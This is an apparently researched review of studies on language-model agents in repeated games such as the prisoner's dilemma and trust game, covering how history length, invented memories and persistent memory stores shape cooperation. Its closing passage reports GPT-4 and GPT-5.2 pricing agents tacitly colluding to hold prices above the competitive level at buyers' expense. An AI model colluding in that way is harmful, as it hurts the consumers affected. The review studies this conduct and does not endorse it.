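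In the trust game's printed rules, one player gets 20 points for defecting on a cooperator, but the other gets only 6, less than the 10 from mutual cooperation, and so has no incentive to defect on a cooperator. No pair can average more than 10 points each under these rules, yet Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's reported average with 80 visible rounds is 10.03. The table may count only one player's points. Alternatively, both players may have been able to get 20 points by defecting on a cooperator, who would get 2 (the ratio of 1.67 above assumes this). Players who took turns exploiting each other would then average 11 points each, more than a pair that always cooperated, so a cooperation rate of 50% could be the best possible result. Anyone who reuses the trust game should first check the code to resolve this.

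### Three runs of a very long game

Each agent made 500 decisions per run, but those decisions aren't independent, because one early defection can affect all later rounds. The effective sample size is therefore closer to three runs than to 1,500 rounds. In some combinations, the runs went in opposite directions. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% in the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. One run near 100% and two near zero would fit those figures, in which case the average doesn't describe any of the runs. Plotting each run separately would show these splits.

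A long window also takes time to fill. In round 10, agents with limits of 10 and 80 rounds both see nine past rounds. The full difference between the two conditions appears only from round 81. Testing an 80-round window therefore requires a game several times longer, and Liu and colleagues' 500 rounds are enough.

But Liu and colleagues told their agents to expect a much shorter game. With a 99% chance of continuing after each round, only 45% of games would reach round 81, and fewer than 1% would reach round 500. They also calculated payoffs that give each round 1% less weight than the one before, which matches the stated odds and puts almost two thirds of the weight on the first 100 rounds. On this measure, going from 2 to 80 visible rounds reduced GPT-OSS-120B's payoff in the trust game by 39%, compared with 51% when all 500 rounds count equally. The harm from long histories is still large,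 but part of it comes from running the game well past the point where it would normally have ended.

### Odd results with one visible round

Some of the strangest results in the sweep are at a history length of one.

| Model and game | 1 visible round | 2 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 0.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 0.1% | 51.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, traveler's dilemma | 0.4% | 99.2% |
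| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 100% | 50.8% |

The agents may be getting stuck in a repeating pattern, which seems more likely than one extra round of evidence changing a model's view of its partner this much. With two players and two actions, a single past round has only four possible outcomes. Suppose a model nearly always responds to a given outcome with the same action. If it defects after mutual defection, one round of mutual defection repeats for the rest of the game, and mutual cooperation repeats in the same way if the model cooperates after it. The whole run then depends on the opening moves and on the model's response to one or two short prompts. Two past rounds have sixteen possible combinations of outcomes, which gives the pair more chances to break the pattern. This explanation fits the all-or-nothing rates, but it is untested.

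Llama-4-Scout-17B's agents also coordinated well, despite their 0.4% cooperation rate. Their average payoff was 4.00 points, so the two agents had evidently settled on claiming 4 each, but only a single, different claim counts as cooperation.

Small standard deviations across runs do not rule out this problem. Gemma-3-12B's rate in the public goods game was 0.0% in all three runs, as one would expect if the same opening led to the same repeated behavior each time. A researcher who wants one condition to represent "short memory" should use two or three rounds and treat a history length of one as a special case.

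### A moving population of agents

Hishiki and colleagues got a much more pessimistic result with much shorter histories. They placed 100 agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a two-dimensional plane, where the agents moved around and played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. Each agent had a personality, given as scores on the "Big Five" traits from psychology, such as agreeableness and extraversion. They varied how many past steps the agents could see, from zero to three.

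With no memory, the average cooperation rate was 0.90, and cooperating agents formed stable clusters. With three remembered steps, the rate was 0.08, and defectors were scattered across the plane. At memory lengths in between, clusters repeatedly formed and fell apart, so an average over time describes those conditions poorly.

The personalities account for part of the effect. When Hishiki and colleagues removed them, cooperation fell from 0.96 to 0.51 as memory grew, a little over half the drop seen with personalities. The agents' behaviour partly followed their assigned traits, so a varied population probably included some who defected readily, which gave the others defections to remember. In this respect personalities work somewhat like injected noise. Hishiki and colleagues describe cooperation without personalities as "broadly maintained", which is generous because the agents ended up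 defecting about half the time. Longer memory therefore reduced cooperation with or without personalities, but the drop was larger with them.

To see how the agents interpreted their memories, Hishiki and colleagues took sentences from the agents' reasoning that contained words such as "past", "previous" or "remember". They scored these with a sentiment classifier, a small language model that rates text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). In the first version of the paper, Gemini's average score fell from about +0.85 with no memory to about −0.45 with three steps of memory. Because this drop could simply reflect how badly the long-memory populations were doing, they repeated the analysis on the first 30 steps, before cooperation had settled at its final level. The score still fell, from about +0.4 to −0.1. They conclude that Gemini interprets its memory more negatively as the memory grows.

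The evidence for this interpretation is fairly weak. The classifier was trained on film reviews, so it may well score an accurate sentence such as "my neighbour defected last time" as negative, however the agent interprets the defection. Agents with more memory also have more past defections to mention. Thirty steps is long enough for the populations to start diverging, so the agents being compared may already have had different experiences. A stronger test would give agents at each memory length the same invented experiences and compare what they write and do.

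The first version also reported the opposite trend for a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 4B, whose cooperation rate rose from 0.28 with no memory to 0.56, 0.63 and 0.77 with one, two and three steps. Hishiki and colleagues argued from this contrast that the effect of memory depends on the model. They removed the Gemma result from the revised version, pending validation. The differences between models in Liu and colleagues' sweep support the broader claim, but the Gemma figures shouldn't count as evidence until the validation appears.

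### Two meanings of "zero memory"

The two studies seem to contradict each other about agents without memory. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, models that saw no past rounds cooperated between 2.7% and 81.7% of the time, and every model cooperated at least 99% of the time when shown one past round. In Hishiki and colleagues' population, agents cooperated most when they had no memory.

Zero history means different things in the two studies. Liu and colleagues' agents know nothing about what their partner has done, so neither player can reciprocate. Hishiki and colleagues' agents still see every neighbour's current strategy, so they can respond to a defector, which allows a basic form of reciprocity without any record of past rounds. In what agents know about the other players, this condition is closer to Liu and colleagues' history length of one than to their zero.

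Lined up this way, the studies no longer contradict each other on the shortest histories, because both find high cooperation when agents know only the other players' latest behaviour. They still disagree about longer histories. With three visible rounds, six of Liu and colleagues' seven models cooperated at least 96.9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and the seventh, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 84.9% of the time. In the other study, Gemini with three remembered steps cooperated only 8% of the time.

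The model is an obvious possible explanation, because Liu and colleagues didn't test Gemini. The structure of the game could matter just as much. In a pair, an agent can punish the player who wronged it. In Hishiki and colleagues' simulation, an agent makes the same move against all its neighbours at a given moment, so if it retaliates against one, it also defects against the cooperative ones, whose memories then include that defection.

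Agents with many neighbours will also rarely see a history without defections. If an agent has 20 neighbours and each independently cooperates 90% of the time, at least one is defecting in 88% of steps, and the chance of three steps in a row without a defection is about 0.2%. An agent that refuses to cooperate after any visible defection would almost never cooperate. That can't be the complete explanation, because the agents with no memory could see current defectors too, and most of them still cooperated. Running Gemini in Liu and colleagues' two-player game, or one of their models on the plane, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

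Listing what remains in the prompt helps researchers design a zero-memory condition, because current strategies, running totals and reputation scores all carry information about the past. An agent's position can too, if other players have been avoiding that agent.

### Evidence on newer models

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and Mistral-7B is older. Nobody appears to have published a sweep of history length on the frontier models of 2026. Recent experiments on newer models vary other things.

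*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. All models had the full history, but the game lasted only ten rounds, so they saw at most nine past rounds. The prompt also announced the number of rounds, which gives players a reason to defect at the end. Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The results can't show how 80 rounds of history would affect any of these models.

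*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reuses an earlier study's protocol on four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare successive generations. It finds a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 model-prompt combinations. The published comparisons in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) are between groups with different mixes of models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20.

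Stronger models may still have this problem, since Liu and colleagues found no simple relationship between it and model size. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated far more than GPT-OSS-20B when agents saw two past rounds, but its cooperation fell almost as low as the smaller model's when they saw eighty. None of these studies shows that cooperation would collapse in a current frontier model. The effect of long histories on such models will remain unknown until someone tests them at a range of history lengths.

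### No, short, medium or full history

An experiment with no history measures how an agent treats a partner it knows nothing about. This makes it a useful baseline and the right setting for studying one-off encounters between strangers. It is a poor test of whether agents can sustain cooperation, because it rules out reciprocity. A low cooperation rate with no history is not enough to call a model selfish, since the same models changed sharply once they could see two rounds.

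Two to five visible rounds are enough for reciprocity, and they gave high cooperation in many of Liu and colleagues' combinations. Prompts stay short, and the window fills almost immediately, so nearly every round of the game tests the intended condition. The range also overlaps with Ma and colleagues' experiment on people, who saw up to four past meetings. However, a short window can make agents look more forgiving than they are. An agent that sees only two rounds loses sight of a defection after two rounds, whether or not it is disposed to forgive. It also can't detect that a partner defects once every ten rounds, so such a partner can exploit it indefinitely.

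A history of ten to twenty rounds is probably the hardest to interpret on its own. At these lengths, cooperation had already collapsed in some models and was still falling in others, and several models gave different results from run to run. A result from a single length in this range may therefore reflect where that model's decline starts more than the effect of memory in general. These lengths are most useful as points within a sweep, where they help to locate the decline. Longer histories don't always reduce cooperation, though. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 kept defecting with a 10-round window but returned to full cooperation when it could see the whole game.

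A full history is the natural choice for studying agents whose software keeps adding to one long transcript. It gives an agent the best chance of recognising slow patterns, and it exposes feuds that a short window hides. But the agent's memory then grows with every round. If cooperation falls between round 20 and round 200, the cause could be the longer record, the agents' accumulated bad experiences or the time that has passed, and a full-history run can't separate them. Adding a run with a fixed window can help, because the record each agent sees stops getting longer once the window is full.

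Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *AgenticSTS*, based on work with single agents. They argue that appending every observation, tool call and reflection to the prompt makes it hard to isolate what any one part of the memory contributes. They instead build a fresh prompt for each decision from selected records, so its size stays bounded however long the run lasts. In a repeated game, the equivalent is to show each agent the moves and payoffs from a fixed number of rounds and leave out its old reasoning. An experimenter who needs the full transcript for realism can still run this version as a control.

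## Testing whether length, content or wording drives the effect

Compared with a two-round history, an 80-round history makes the prompt longer, usually contains more defections, and repeats the same action labels many more times. Any of these differences could explain a fall in cooperation, and each calls for a different remedy. If the cause is length, the experimenter should shorten the prompt. If the cause is the recorded defections, a shorter history helps only because it leaves some of them out. If agents tend to repeat whichever label appears most often, the fall has little to do with trust and might disappear under a different format.

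### Can the agents read their history?

These explanations all assume that the agents can read the log. To test comprehension in three 100-round games, Fontana and colleagues asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in every round about the rules, the sequence of moves and the running totals, with questions about every earlier round. The partner moved at random, so the models couldn't guess the answers from a pattern.

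The mostly high scores rule out the simplest failure, in which a model can't find or parse a line of the log. But they are averages over whole games, so they could hide a decline in the late rounds, when the log is longest. A model may also answer a direct question correctly and still use the same fact poorly when it chooses a move.

Llama 2, which returned to full cooperation only when it could see the whole game, may have had this last problem. Its partner in that test was a script that always defected, so the only sensible response was to defect. Llama 2 defected consistently after 5 to 10 rounds, but after round 50 it cooperated fully. Retaliation can't explain this, and copying is an unlikely cause because defections outnumbered cooperative moves in the log throughout.

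Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tends to choose positive-sounding options and uses long prompts poorly. If so, length itself raised cooperation. The behavior of Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did not change with history length, so the effect may be a weakness of Llama 2, an older model.

### Replacing real rounds with invented cooperation

Memory sanitisation keeps the number of visible rounds fixed and changes what they contain. Liu and colleagues tested it in the trust game with five models, always showing 80 rounds. The most recent rounds came from the agents' own ongoing game, and the older ones were invented rounds in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points. The table gives cooperation rates (%), with the ordinary two-round condition from the main sweep in the last row.

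| Visible history | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout-17B | Gemma-3-12B | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real rounds | 6.9 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 34.8 | 3.4 |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 31.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| 70 invented, 10 real | 65.8 | 70.8 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 26.4 |
| 78 invented, 2 real | 97.4 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 | 36.3 |
| 2 real rounds only | 50.8 | 45.0 | 51.2 | 37.8 | 28.7 |

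Most of the agents with 78 invented rounds in their 80-round history cooperated far more, so length alone can't explain the collapse in cooperation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of memory is the cause.

The last two rows complicate that conclusion. Agents in both conditions see two real rounds, so if the invented rounds only pushed defections out of view, cooperation should return to about its two-round level. In three of the five models, it rose at least 30 points above that level. The invented rounds therefore did more than remove defections, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the recovery came from that removal and how much from their other effects.

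The extra cooperation could come from restored trust, since a long record of cooperation gives an agent good reason to think its partner reliable. The agent could also be imitating the prompt, since another A0 is a likely continuation after 78 lines in which "You" chose A0. Or it may be following the payoffs, because A0 earned 10 points in every invented round.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the last two tendencies in a simpler task, where a model repeatedly picks one of ten buttons with unknown average rewards. They gave Gemma 2 models invented histories that repeated one button up to 100 times, whether or not its rewards were high. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model, which tended to pick the button with the best reward so far.

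If copying weakens with model size in this way, it explains the sanitisation results rather poorly. The invented rounds raised Llama-3.3-70B 47 points above its two-round level, but raised Mistral-7B, the smallest of the five models, by only 8. Trust and payoff-following are both still consistent with these results. The comparison is only suggestive, because the five models come from different families and the button task has no partner. Liu and colleagues do give copying a role in the original collapse, proposing that a prompt full of defections skews what the model is likely to write next.

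A second version, in the traveler's dilemma, is better controlled because both conditions contain invented rounds. In one condition, both players claimed 5 in every invented round. Liu and colleagues built the other, mixed history by sampling claims from the distribution in real play, then changing every 3 to 2 and every 4 to 5. With two real rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the all-cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 52.4% and 28.8%. Since both histories were equally long and equally artificial, the difference must come from their content, although imitation could explain it as well as distrust could.

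GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42.0% of the time in this game with only two real rounds, and 41.8% with 78 lines of cooperation added. This counts against both a length effect and strong imitation, at least for that model and game.

Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B stayed at or near 100% after both kinds of history, which Liu and colleagues interpret as immunity to the invented defections. But both models had claimed 5 almost every time in ordinary play at most history lengths. If the invented rounds followed each model's own past claims, as the description suggests, these two models saw hardly any defections, so their results are little evidence of immunity.

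### How much could length matter?

Sanitisation shows that length isn't sufficient for a collapse, but length might still contribute to one. Research outside games is divided on this. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that padding prompts with 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered the performance of Mistral-7B by up to 17% and of Llama-3-8B by up to 20%. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

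Yinuo Liu (2026), who is not the Liu of *The Memory Curse*, reports a much milder result with ordinary visible text in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. The task was to find a four-digit code in the prompt. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text. When the padding consisted of similar statements about codes, accuracy fell to 11–21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a second code for the same item.

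The kind of padding also matters. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Yinuo Liu found that 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Blank space is therefore a poor way to test the effect of length.

Game logs are short by these standards. Liu and colleagues cut the inputs for their fine-tuning experiment at 3,072 tokens, which was enough for 99% of examples drawn from a range of history lengths. At that size, length alone probably had little effect. Competition between old and new rounds is a more plausible cause. If a partner defected for 60 rounds and then started cooperating, most of the log is out of date. But finding a code is a different task from choosing a move, and Yinuo Liu tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, so those results are more useful for designing controls than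 for explaining what happened in the games.

### Pairing short and long memories

In self-play with equal memories, a bad run affects every agent, so it's hard to tell which agent is responding to what. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed agents that saw two rounds of history with copies of the same model that saw eighty. The trust game had one of each, and the public goods game had one short-memory agent and two long-memory agents. The table gives cooperation rates (%) and gaps in percentage points.

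| Model | Trust game: 2 rounds | Trust game: 80 rounds | Gap | Public goods: 2 rounds | Public goods: 80 rounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0 | 17.7 | 20.3 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3 | 5.3 | 17.0 | 37.7 | 5.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2 | 12.9 | 19.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 32.3 | 4.2 | 28.1 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.5 | 10.3 | 70.6 | 48.8 | 21.8 |

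The short-memory agent cooperated more in every trust-game pair, by up to 28 points. Both agents played the same game, so a shared run of bad rounds can't explain the gap. Their roles might explain some of it, because the short-memory agent was always Player 1 and, under the printed rules, only one player can earn 20 points by defecting on a cooperator. If that player was the long-memory agent, it had a stronger temptation to defect. Swapping the roles in half the runs would show whether they contribute to the gap.

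This problem doesn't arise in the public goods game, because all players face the same payoffs. The gap in that game reached 33 points in GPT-OSS-20B and 22 in Mistral-7B, but was about 5 points or less in the other three models.

Liu and colleagues describe short memory as a working form of forgiveness. In the GPT-OSS-20B group, it also let the long-memory agents exploit the short-memory agent. Judging by the contribution rates, the short-memory agent earned about 0.86 points a round and each long-memory agent about 1.19. If nobody had ever contributed, each of the three would have earned 1 point a round.

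They also claim that even one long-memory agent lowers the group's cooperation. This was true for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B. In groups of three GPT-OSS-20B agents, cooperation was 47% when all had short memories, 28% when one had a long memory, and 16% when two did. But in groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B, cooperation rose from 83% to 89% with one long-memory agent and 90% with two, and fell to 46% only when all three had long memories.

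In one baseline for this comparison, three long-memory copies of GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 21.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points. The same condition gave 5.2% in the main sweep, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Three runs can evidently give similar results and still miss an outcome that appears in the next three.

Results from mixed groups link the effect to what each agent sees, but they don't explain it, because the 80-round agent differs from its partner in several ways. It has a longer prompt, sees more defections and has more of its own past defections to copy.

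### Counting words in the agents' reasoning

To examine the agents' motives more directly, Liu and colleagues counted defensive and cooperative words in the reasoning that agents wrote before each move. The defensive words include "betray", "risk" and "retaliate", and the cooperative words include "trust", "mutual" and "forgive". As history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, the frequency of defensive words changed little, by between −11% and +7% in the five models. Cooperative words became rarer in all five, by 7% in Llama-4-Scout-17B and 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents lose their cooperative intent more than they become suspicious.

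The counts are evidence against the idea that long histories fill the agents' reasoning with hostile language, which is roughly what the sentiment scores of Hishiki and colleagues suggested for Gemini. They are weaker evidence about intent. "Cooperate" and "defect" are on the lists, so an agent changes the count just by naming its move. Agents will also write less about cooperating when cooperation has collapsed for other reasons. Some words can also be counted in the wrong category. "Optimal" counts as cooperative even in "defecting is optimal", and "deviate" counts as defensive even when an agent is explaining why it shouldn't.

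A similar problem affects a second pair of word lists, one of forward-looking terms ("future", "reputation") and one of history-following terms ("pattern", "consistently"). At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matches in combinations classed as immune and 34% in the rest. But an agent that sees 80 past rounds has more patterns to describe. When Llama-4-Scout-17B noted that both players had "consistently" made the highest claim, and chose it again, "consistently" counted as a history-following term.

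Liu and colleagues also report that some highly cooperative models mention defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning texts, and argue that these models notice past defections and override them. But many of those models rarely encountered a defection. They may instead have been considering what would happen if they defected, which the prompt encourages by mentioning long-run payoffs. Human readers or a second model could check this by sorting the mentions into past and hypothetical defections.

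### Training a model to look ahead

Word counts can't show whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, so Liu and colleagues tried to change the reasoning directly. They collected texts that six models had written in the public goods game and used Llama-3.3-70B to score 12,000 of them on how forward-looking, coherent and specific they were. After further filtering, they used the remaining 1,751 texts to fine-tune (further train) Mistral-7B. The table gives Mistral-7B's cooperation rates (%) before and after fine-tuning.

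| Game | 2 rounds: before → after | Gain | 80 rounds: before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 → 100.0 | 3.1 | 85.3 → 100.0 | 14.7 |
| Public goods | 74.9 → 99.9 | 25.0 | 50.3 → 99.9 | 49.6 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 → 71.0 | 45.8 | 16.6 → 95.9 | 79.3 |
| Trust game | 37.8 → 92.1 | 54.3 | 34.8 → 100.0 | 65.2 |

Most of the gains at 80 rounds aren't specific to long histories. In the trust game, the untrained model cooperated only 3 points less with 80 rounds of history than with two, and training raised cooperation by 54 points even at two rounds. A fairer measure of protection against long histories is the gain at 80 rounds minus the gain at two, which ranges from 11 to 34 points across the four games.

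It is also unclear whether the model learned to think ahead or just to cooperate. Liu and colleagues selected the training texts for their reasoning, never for the action, but 98% of the forward-looking texts ended in cooperation.

Liu and colleagues reply that the training carried over to games with different action labels. This is a good argument for the traveler's dilemma, where A0 is the lowest claim and A3 is cooperation, so a model that had only learned to write A0 would have defected. It doesn't work for the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, where A0 means cooperation, as it did in the training data. The main text says the prisoner's dilemma used "Option A/B", but the printed prompt asks for A0 or A1. Even the traveler's dilemma result fits a model that has learned to pick whichever option is cooperative.

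Training a second copy of the model on cooperative texts that appeal to fairness and never mention the future would help to separate the effect of the texts' forward-looking style from that of the cooperative actions in them. If that copy cooperates just as much, looking ahead didn't cause the cooperation. Pairing the agent with a partner that always defects would be a simpler test. An agent that thinks about future payoffs should stop cooperating with such a partner, while one that has learned to cooperate regardless will continue and earn nothing.

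### Controls that would separate the explanations

*Neutral filler* tests length. The agent sees two real rounds, plus unrelated visible text as long as the other 78 rounds. If it cooperates as often as it does with two rounds alone, length isn't the problem. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) separated the effect of the filler's content from the effect of position by padding maths problems with other problems and their solutions, with other problems alone, or with Wikipedia and news prose. A repeated-game experiment could similarly compare a clearly labelled log from two other players, a description of the game with no moves in it, and news prose.

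*Relabelled actions* test whether an agent is copying labels from the history. Using A1 for cooperation throughout half the runs is good practice, but it only detects a general preference for one label. To test for copying, the labels must change between the history and the decision. For example, the past rounds could use K and M and the current choice A and B, with a line explaining which labels match. An agent that distrusts its partner can still act on the history, but an agent that repeats the most common label can't, because that label is no longer an option. Some models may mismatch the labels, so this version needs its own comprehension check.

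*Splitting the two players' moves* would test the same thing more sharply. In both published sanitised conditions, the agent's invented moves always matched its partner's. Suppose instead that the invented history showed the agent cooperating in all 80 rounds and its partner always defecting. An agent that copies its own past moves would then cooperate, while one that distrusts its partner or follows payoffs would defect.

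The table gives the cooperation rate that each explanation alone predicts for a model that cooperates often with two real rounds of history and rarely with eighty.

| What the agent sees | Length | Distrust | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 real rounds plus long neutral text | Low | High | High |
| 80 real rounds, new labels for the current choice | Low | Low | Near chance |
| 80 invented rounds: agent cooperated, partner defected | Low | Low | High |

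*Shuffled order* tests whether the agent responds to the sequence of events or only to the totals. Shuffling 80 real rounds keeps the length and the number of defections the same. The experimenter should renumber the lines afterwards, or the model could work out the original order. The test is informative only for mixed records, such as one in which a partner defected early and cooperated later, because shuffling 80 rounds of mutual defection changes nothing.

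A *scripted partner*, which plays a fixed list of moves, removes the feedback that complicates all the self-play results. In self-play, each move becomes part of both players' next prompts, so a small initial difference can grow. This may explain some of the recovery under sanitisation, as slightly more cooperative agents added better real rounds to each other's histories. A scripted partner behaves the same way towards every agent, whatever the agent's history length. But it never rewards cooperation, so the best reply is to defect. A low cooperation rate therefore doesn't indicate a fault, and only the difference between history lengths is informative.

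Most of these controls don't need a full game. The experimenter can save a few hundred logs from earlier runs, edit each one in the ways described and ask the model for a single decision on every version. This removes the effect that each decision has on later ones in a full game.

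## Adding notes, summaries and records that persist

The controls above all edit a log of actual moves. An agent with a persistent store may never see such a log.

Raising the history length automatically adds rounds to the prompt, and each line stays accurate until it passes out of the window. A persistent store needs three extra steps: writing a record of the event, deciding whether to keep it, and copying it into the prompt when the agent makes a relevant decision. In some designs ordinary software does all of this, and in others the model does part of it.

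A past defection can get lost at any of the three steps. Suppose a partner defects in round 12. The agent may write only "partner mostly cooperates". If it records the defection, a later rewrite may drop that line, or the search may return something else. With invented chances of 90% that the agent records the defection, 80% that the line survives rewriting and 70% that the search returns it, the agent sees it about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50).

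A store can also make a defection influence an agent for longer than a window would. An agent with a history length of 80 can no longer see round 12 in round 93. But if it wrote "never trust this partner" in round 13, and the software keeps copying that sentence into the prompt, the agent may still be acting on round 12 in round 500. By then it can't check what the partner did in that round, or in most of the rounds since. Adding a store could therefore make an agent more or less forgiving, depending on what gets written and kept.

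### The memory stream

Park, O'Brien and colleagues introduced an influential design for such a store in *Generative Agents* (2023). They ran 25 agents, all using GPT-3.5, in a small simulated town for two simulated days. The course text *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still covers the design, and Piatti and colleagues adapted it for GovSim.

Each agent has a memory stream, which is a list of everything it has perceived, done and thought. An entry consists of a sentence in plain English, the time the software created it and the time the software last retrieved it. Most entries are simple observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The full list soon becomes too long for the prompt, so before each decision the software scores every entry on three measures:

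- *Recency* starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the software last retrieved the entry.
- *Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the entry is new. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- *Relevance* is the similarity between the entry and a query about the current situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates how closely they point in the same direction.

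The software then rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the three with equal weight. It puts the top-scoring entries into the prompt until they fill the available space.

In an invented example, Ana is deciding whether to lend Ben her fishing nets. Two hours ago, Ben shared his catch with her, and the model rated that memory 3 for importance. Ten days ago, he sold some nets she had lent him, and the model rated that memory 8. In Ana's memory stream, the longest any entry has gone without being retrieved is 20 days, the newest entry is from this moment, and importance ratings range from 1 to 9. Both memories are about equally relevant to the query.

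| | Ben shared his catch | Ben sold the borrowed nets |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since last retrieval | 2 | 240 |
| Recency before rescaling | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Recency after rescaling | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Importance after rescaling | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Relevance after rescaling (assumed) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Total score** | **2.14** | **2.01** |

If the prompt has room for only one of the two memories, Ana sees that Ben shared his catch but not that he sold her nets. With the other numbers unchanged, the memory of the betrayal would have ranked first for about a week after it was last retrieved.

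Recency is measured from a memory's last retrieval, which can be long after the event. If the software had retrieved the betrayal yesterday for another decision, its score would be 2.65 and it would easily rank first. Each retrieval resets a memory's recency, which otherwise keeps falling, even for a memory that only narrowly misses selection. Two agents with identical experiences can thus retrieve different memories because they were asked different questions earlier.

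Rescaling makes an entry's recency score depend on how far back the stream goes. At a loss of 0.5% an hour, an entry keeps 79% of its recency after two days. In a simulation that has lasted only two days, that entry may have the lowest recency in the stream, and rescaling then reduces its score to 0. In Ana's stream, which goes back 20 days, an entry of the same age would score 0.76. Anyone who borrows these settings for a repeated game should work out how an early defection would score over the planned number of rounds.

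### From observations to reflections

The stream also contains conclusions that the agent draws in reflection steps. The software triggers a reflection step when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a simulated day. It takes 19 events rated 8 to trigger one, or 51 events rated 3, so an agent reflects more often in eventful periods.

The software shows the model the 100 most recent entries and asks for the three most salient high-level questions it could answer from them. The software then retrieves entries relevant to each question, including earlier reflections, and asks the model for five insights and the numbers of the entries that support each one. It adds the insights to the stream as new entries, with links to the supporting entries.

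Because prompt space is limited, the prompt may then include an insight such as "Ben is unreliable" without the observations it came from. Researchers can still follow the links from the insight back to those observations, which makes this design easier to audit than a free-form summary.

Park and colleagues found several retrieval failures. One agent, Rajiv, had heard that a neighbour was running for mayor but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Another, Tom, remembered that he planned to discuss the election at a party but wasn't sure there was a party. A third recalled the candidacy but added an announcement that nobody had mentioned. In a repeated game, the corresponding errors would be forgetting a defection, remembering a plan to retaliate but not the reason for it, and inventing a promise that the partner then appears to break.

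To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents and asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability. The full version was rated 29.9. Removing reflections lowered the rating to 26.9, removing plans as well lowered it to 25.6, and removing all access to the stream lowered it to 21.2. These ratings measure how lifelike the answers seemed, which isn't necessarily related to cooperation, since an agent that bears a grudge may be more believable than one that forgives.

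All the versions also answered from memories that the full version had built up, so the test can't show how the town would have developed without memory. Park and colleagues chose this approach because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. A researcher studying cooperation, though, wants to measure that divergence. A second complication is that the agents were very agreeable to begin with, which Park and colleagues suspect was due to the model's training to follow instructions. The agent who organised the party rarely turned down a suggestion, even when it didn't suit her.

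### Notes that pricing agents write for themselves

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied two competing sellers, each run by a GPT-4 agent that set a price in each of 300 periods. The sellers face a social dilemma because both earn more, at the buyers' expense, if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other.

Each agent's prompt contained a verbatim record of the last 100 periods, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits. It also contained two files, one for plans and one for insights, which the agent rewrote from scratch every period and the rival couldn't read. The agent could know about an event more than 100 periods old only if every rewrite since then had preserved the information. Even if each rewrite had a 99% chance of preserving a fact, the fact would have only a 37% chance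 of surviving 100 rewrites.

Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions that Fish and colleagues tried. They got a similar result in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, whose average price was 1.79. In this market, the competitive price is 1.47, the monopoly price is 1.92, and each unit costs 1 to make.

To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted saved runs at points between periods 2 and 13 and replaced the agent's plans. Prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs when the new text was a sentence about avoiding a price war, and 0.038 lower when it was a sentence about undercutting the rival. Each change is about 4% of a monopolist's mark-up. They also blanked the insights file, but because they did so in both tests, that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

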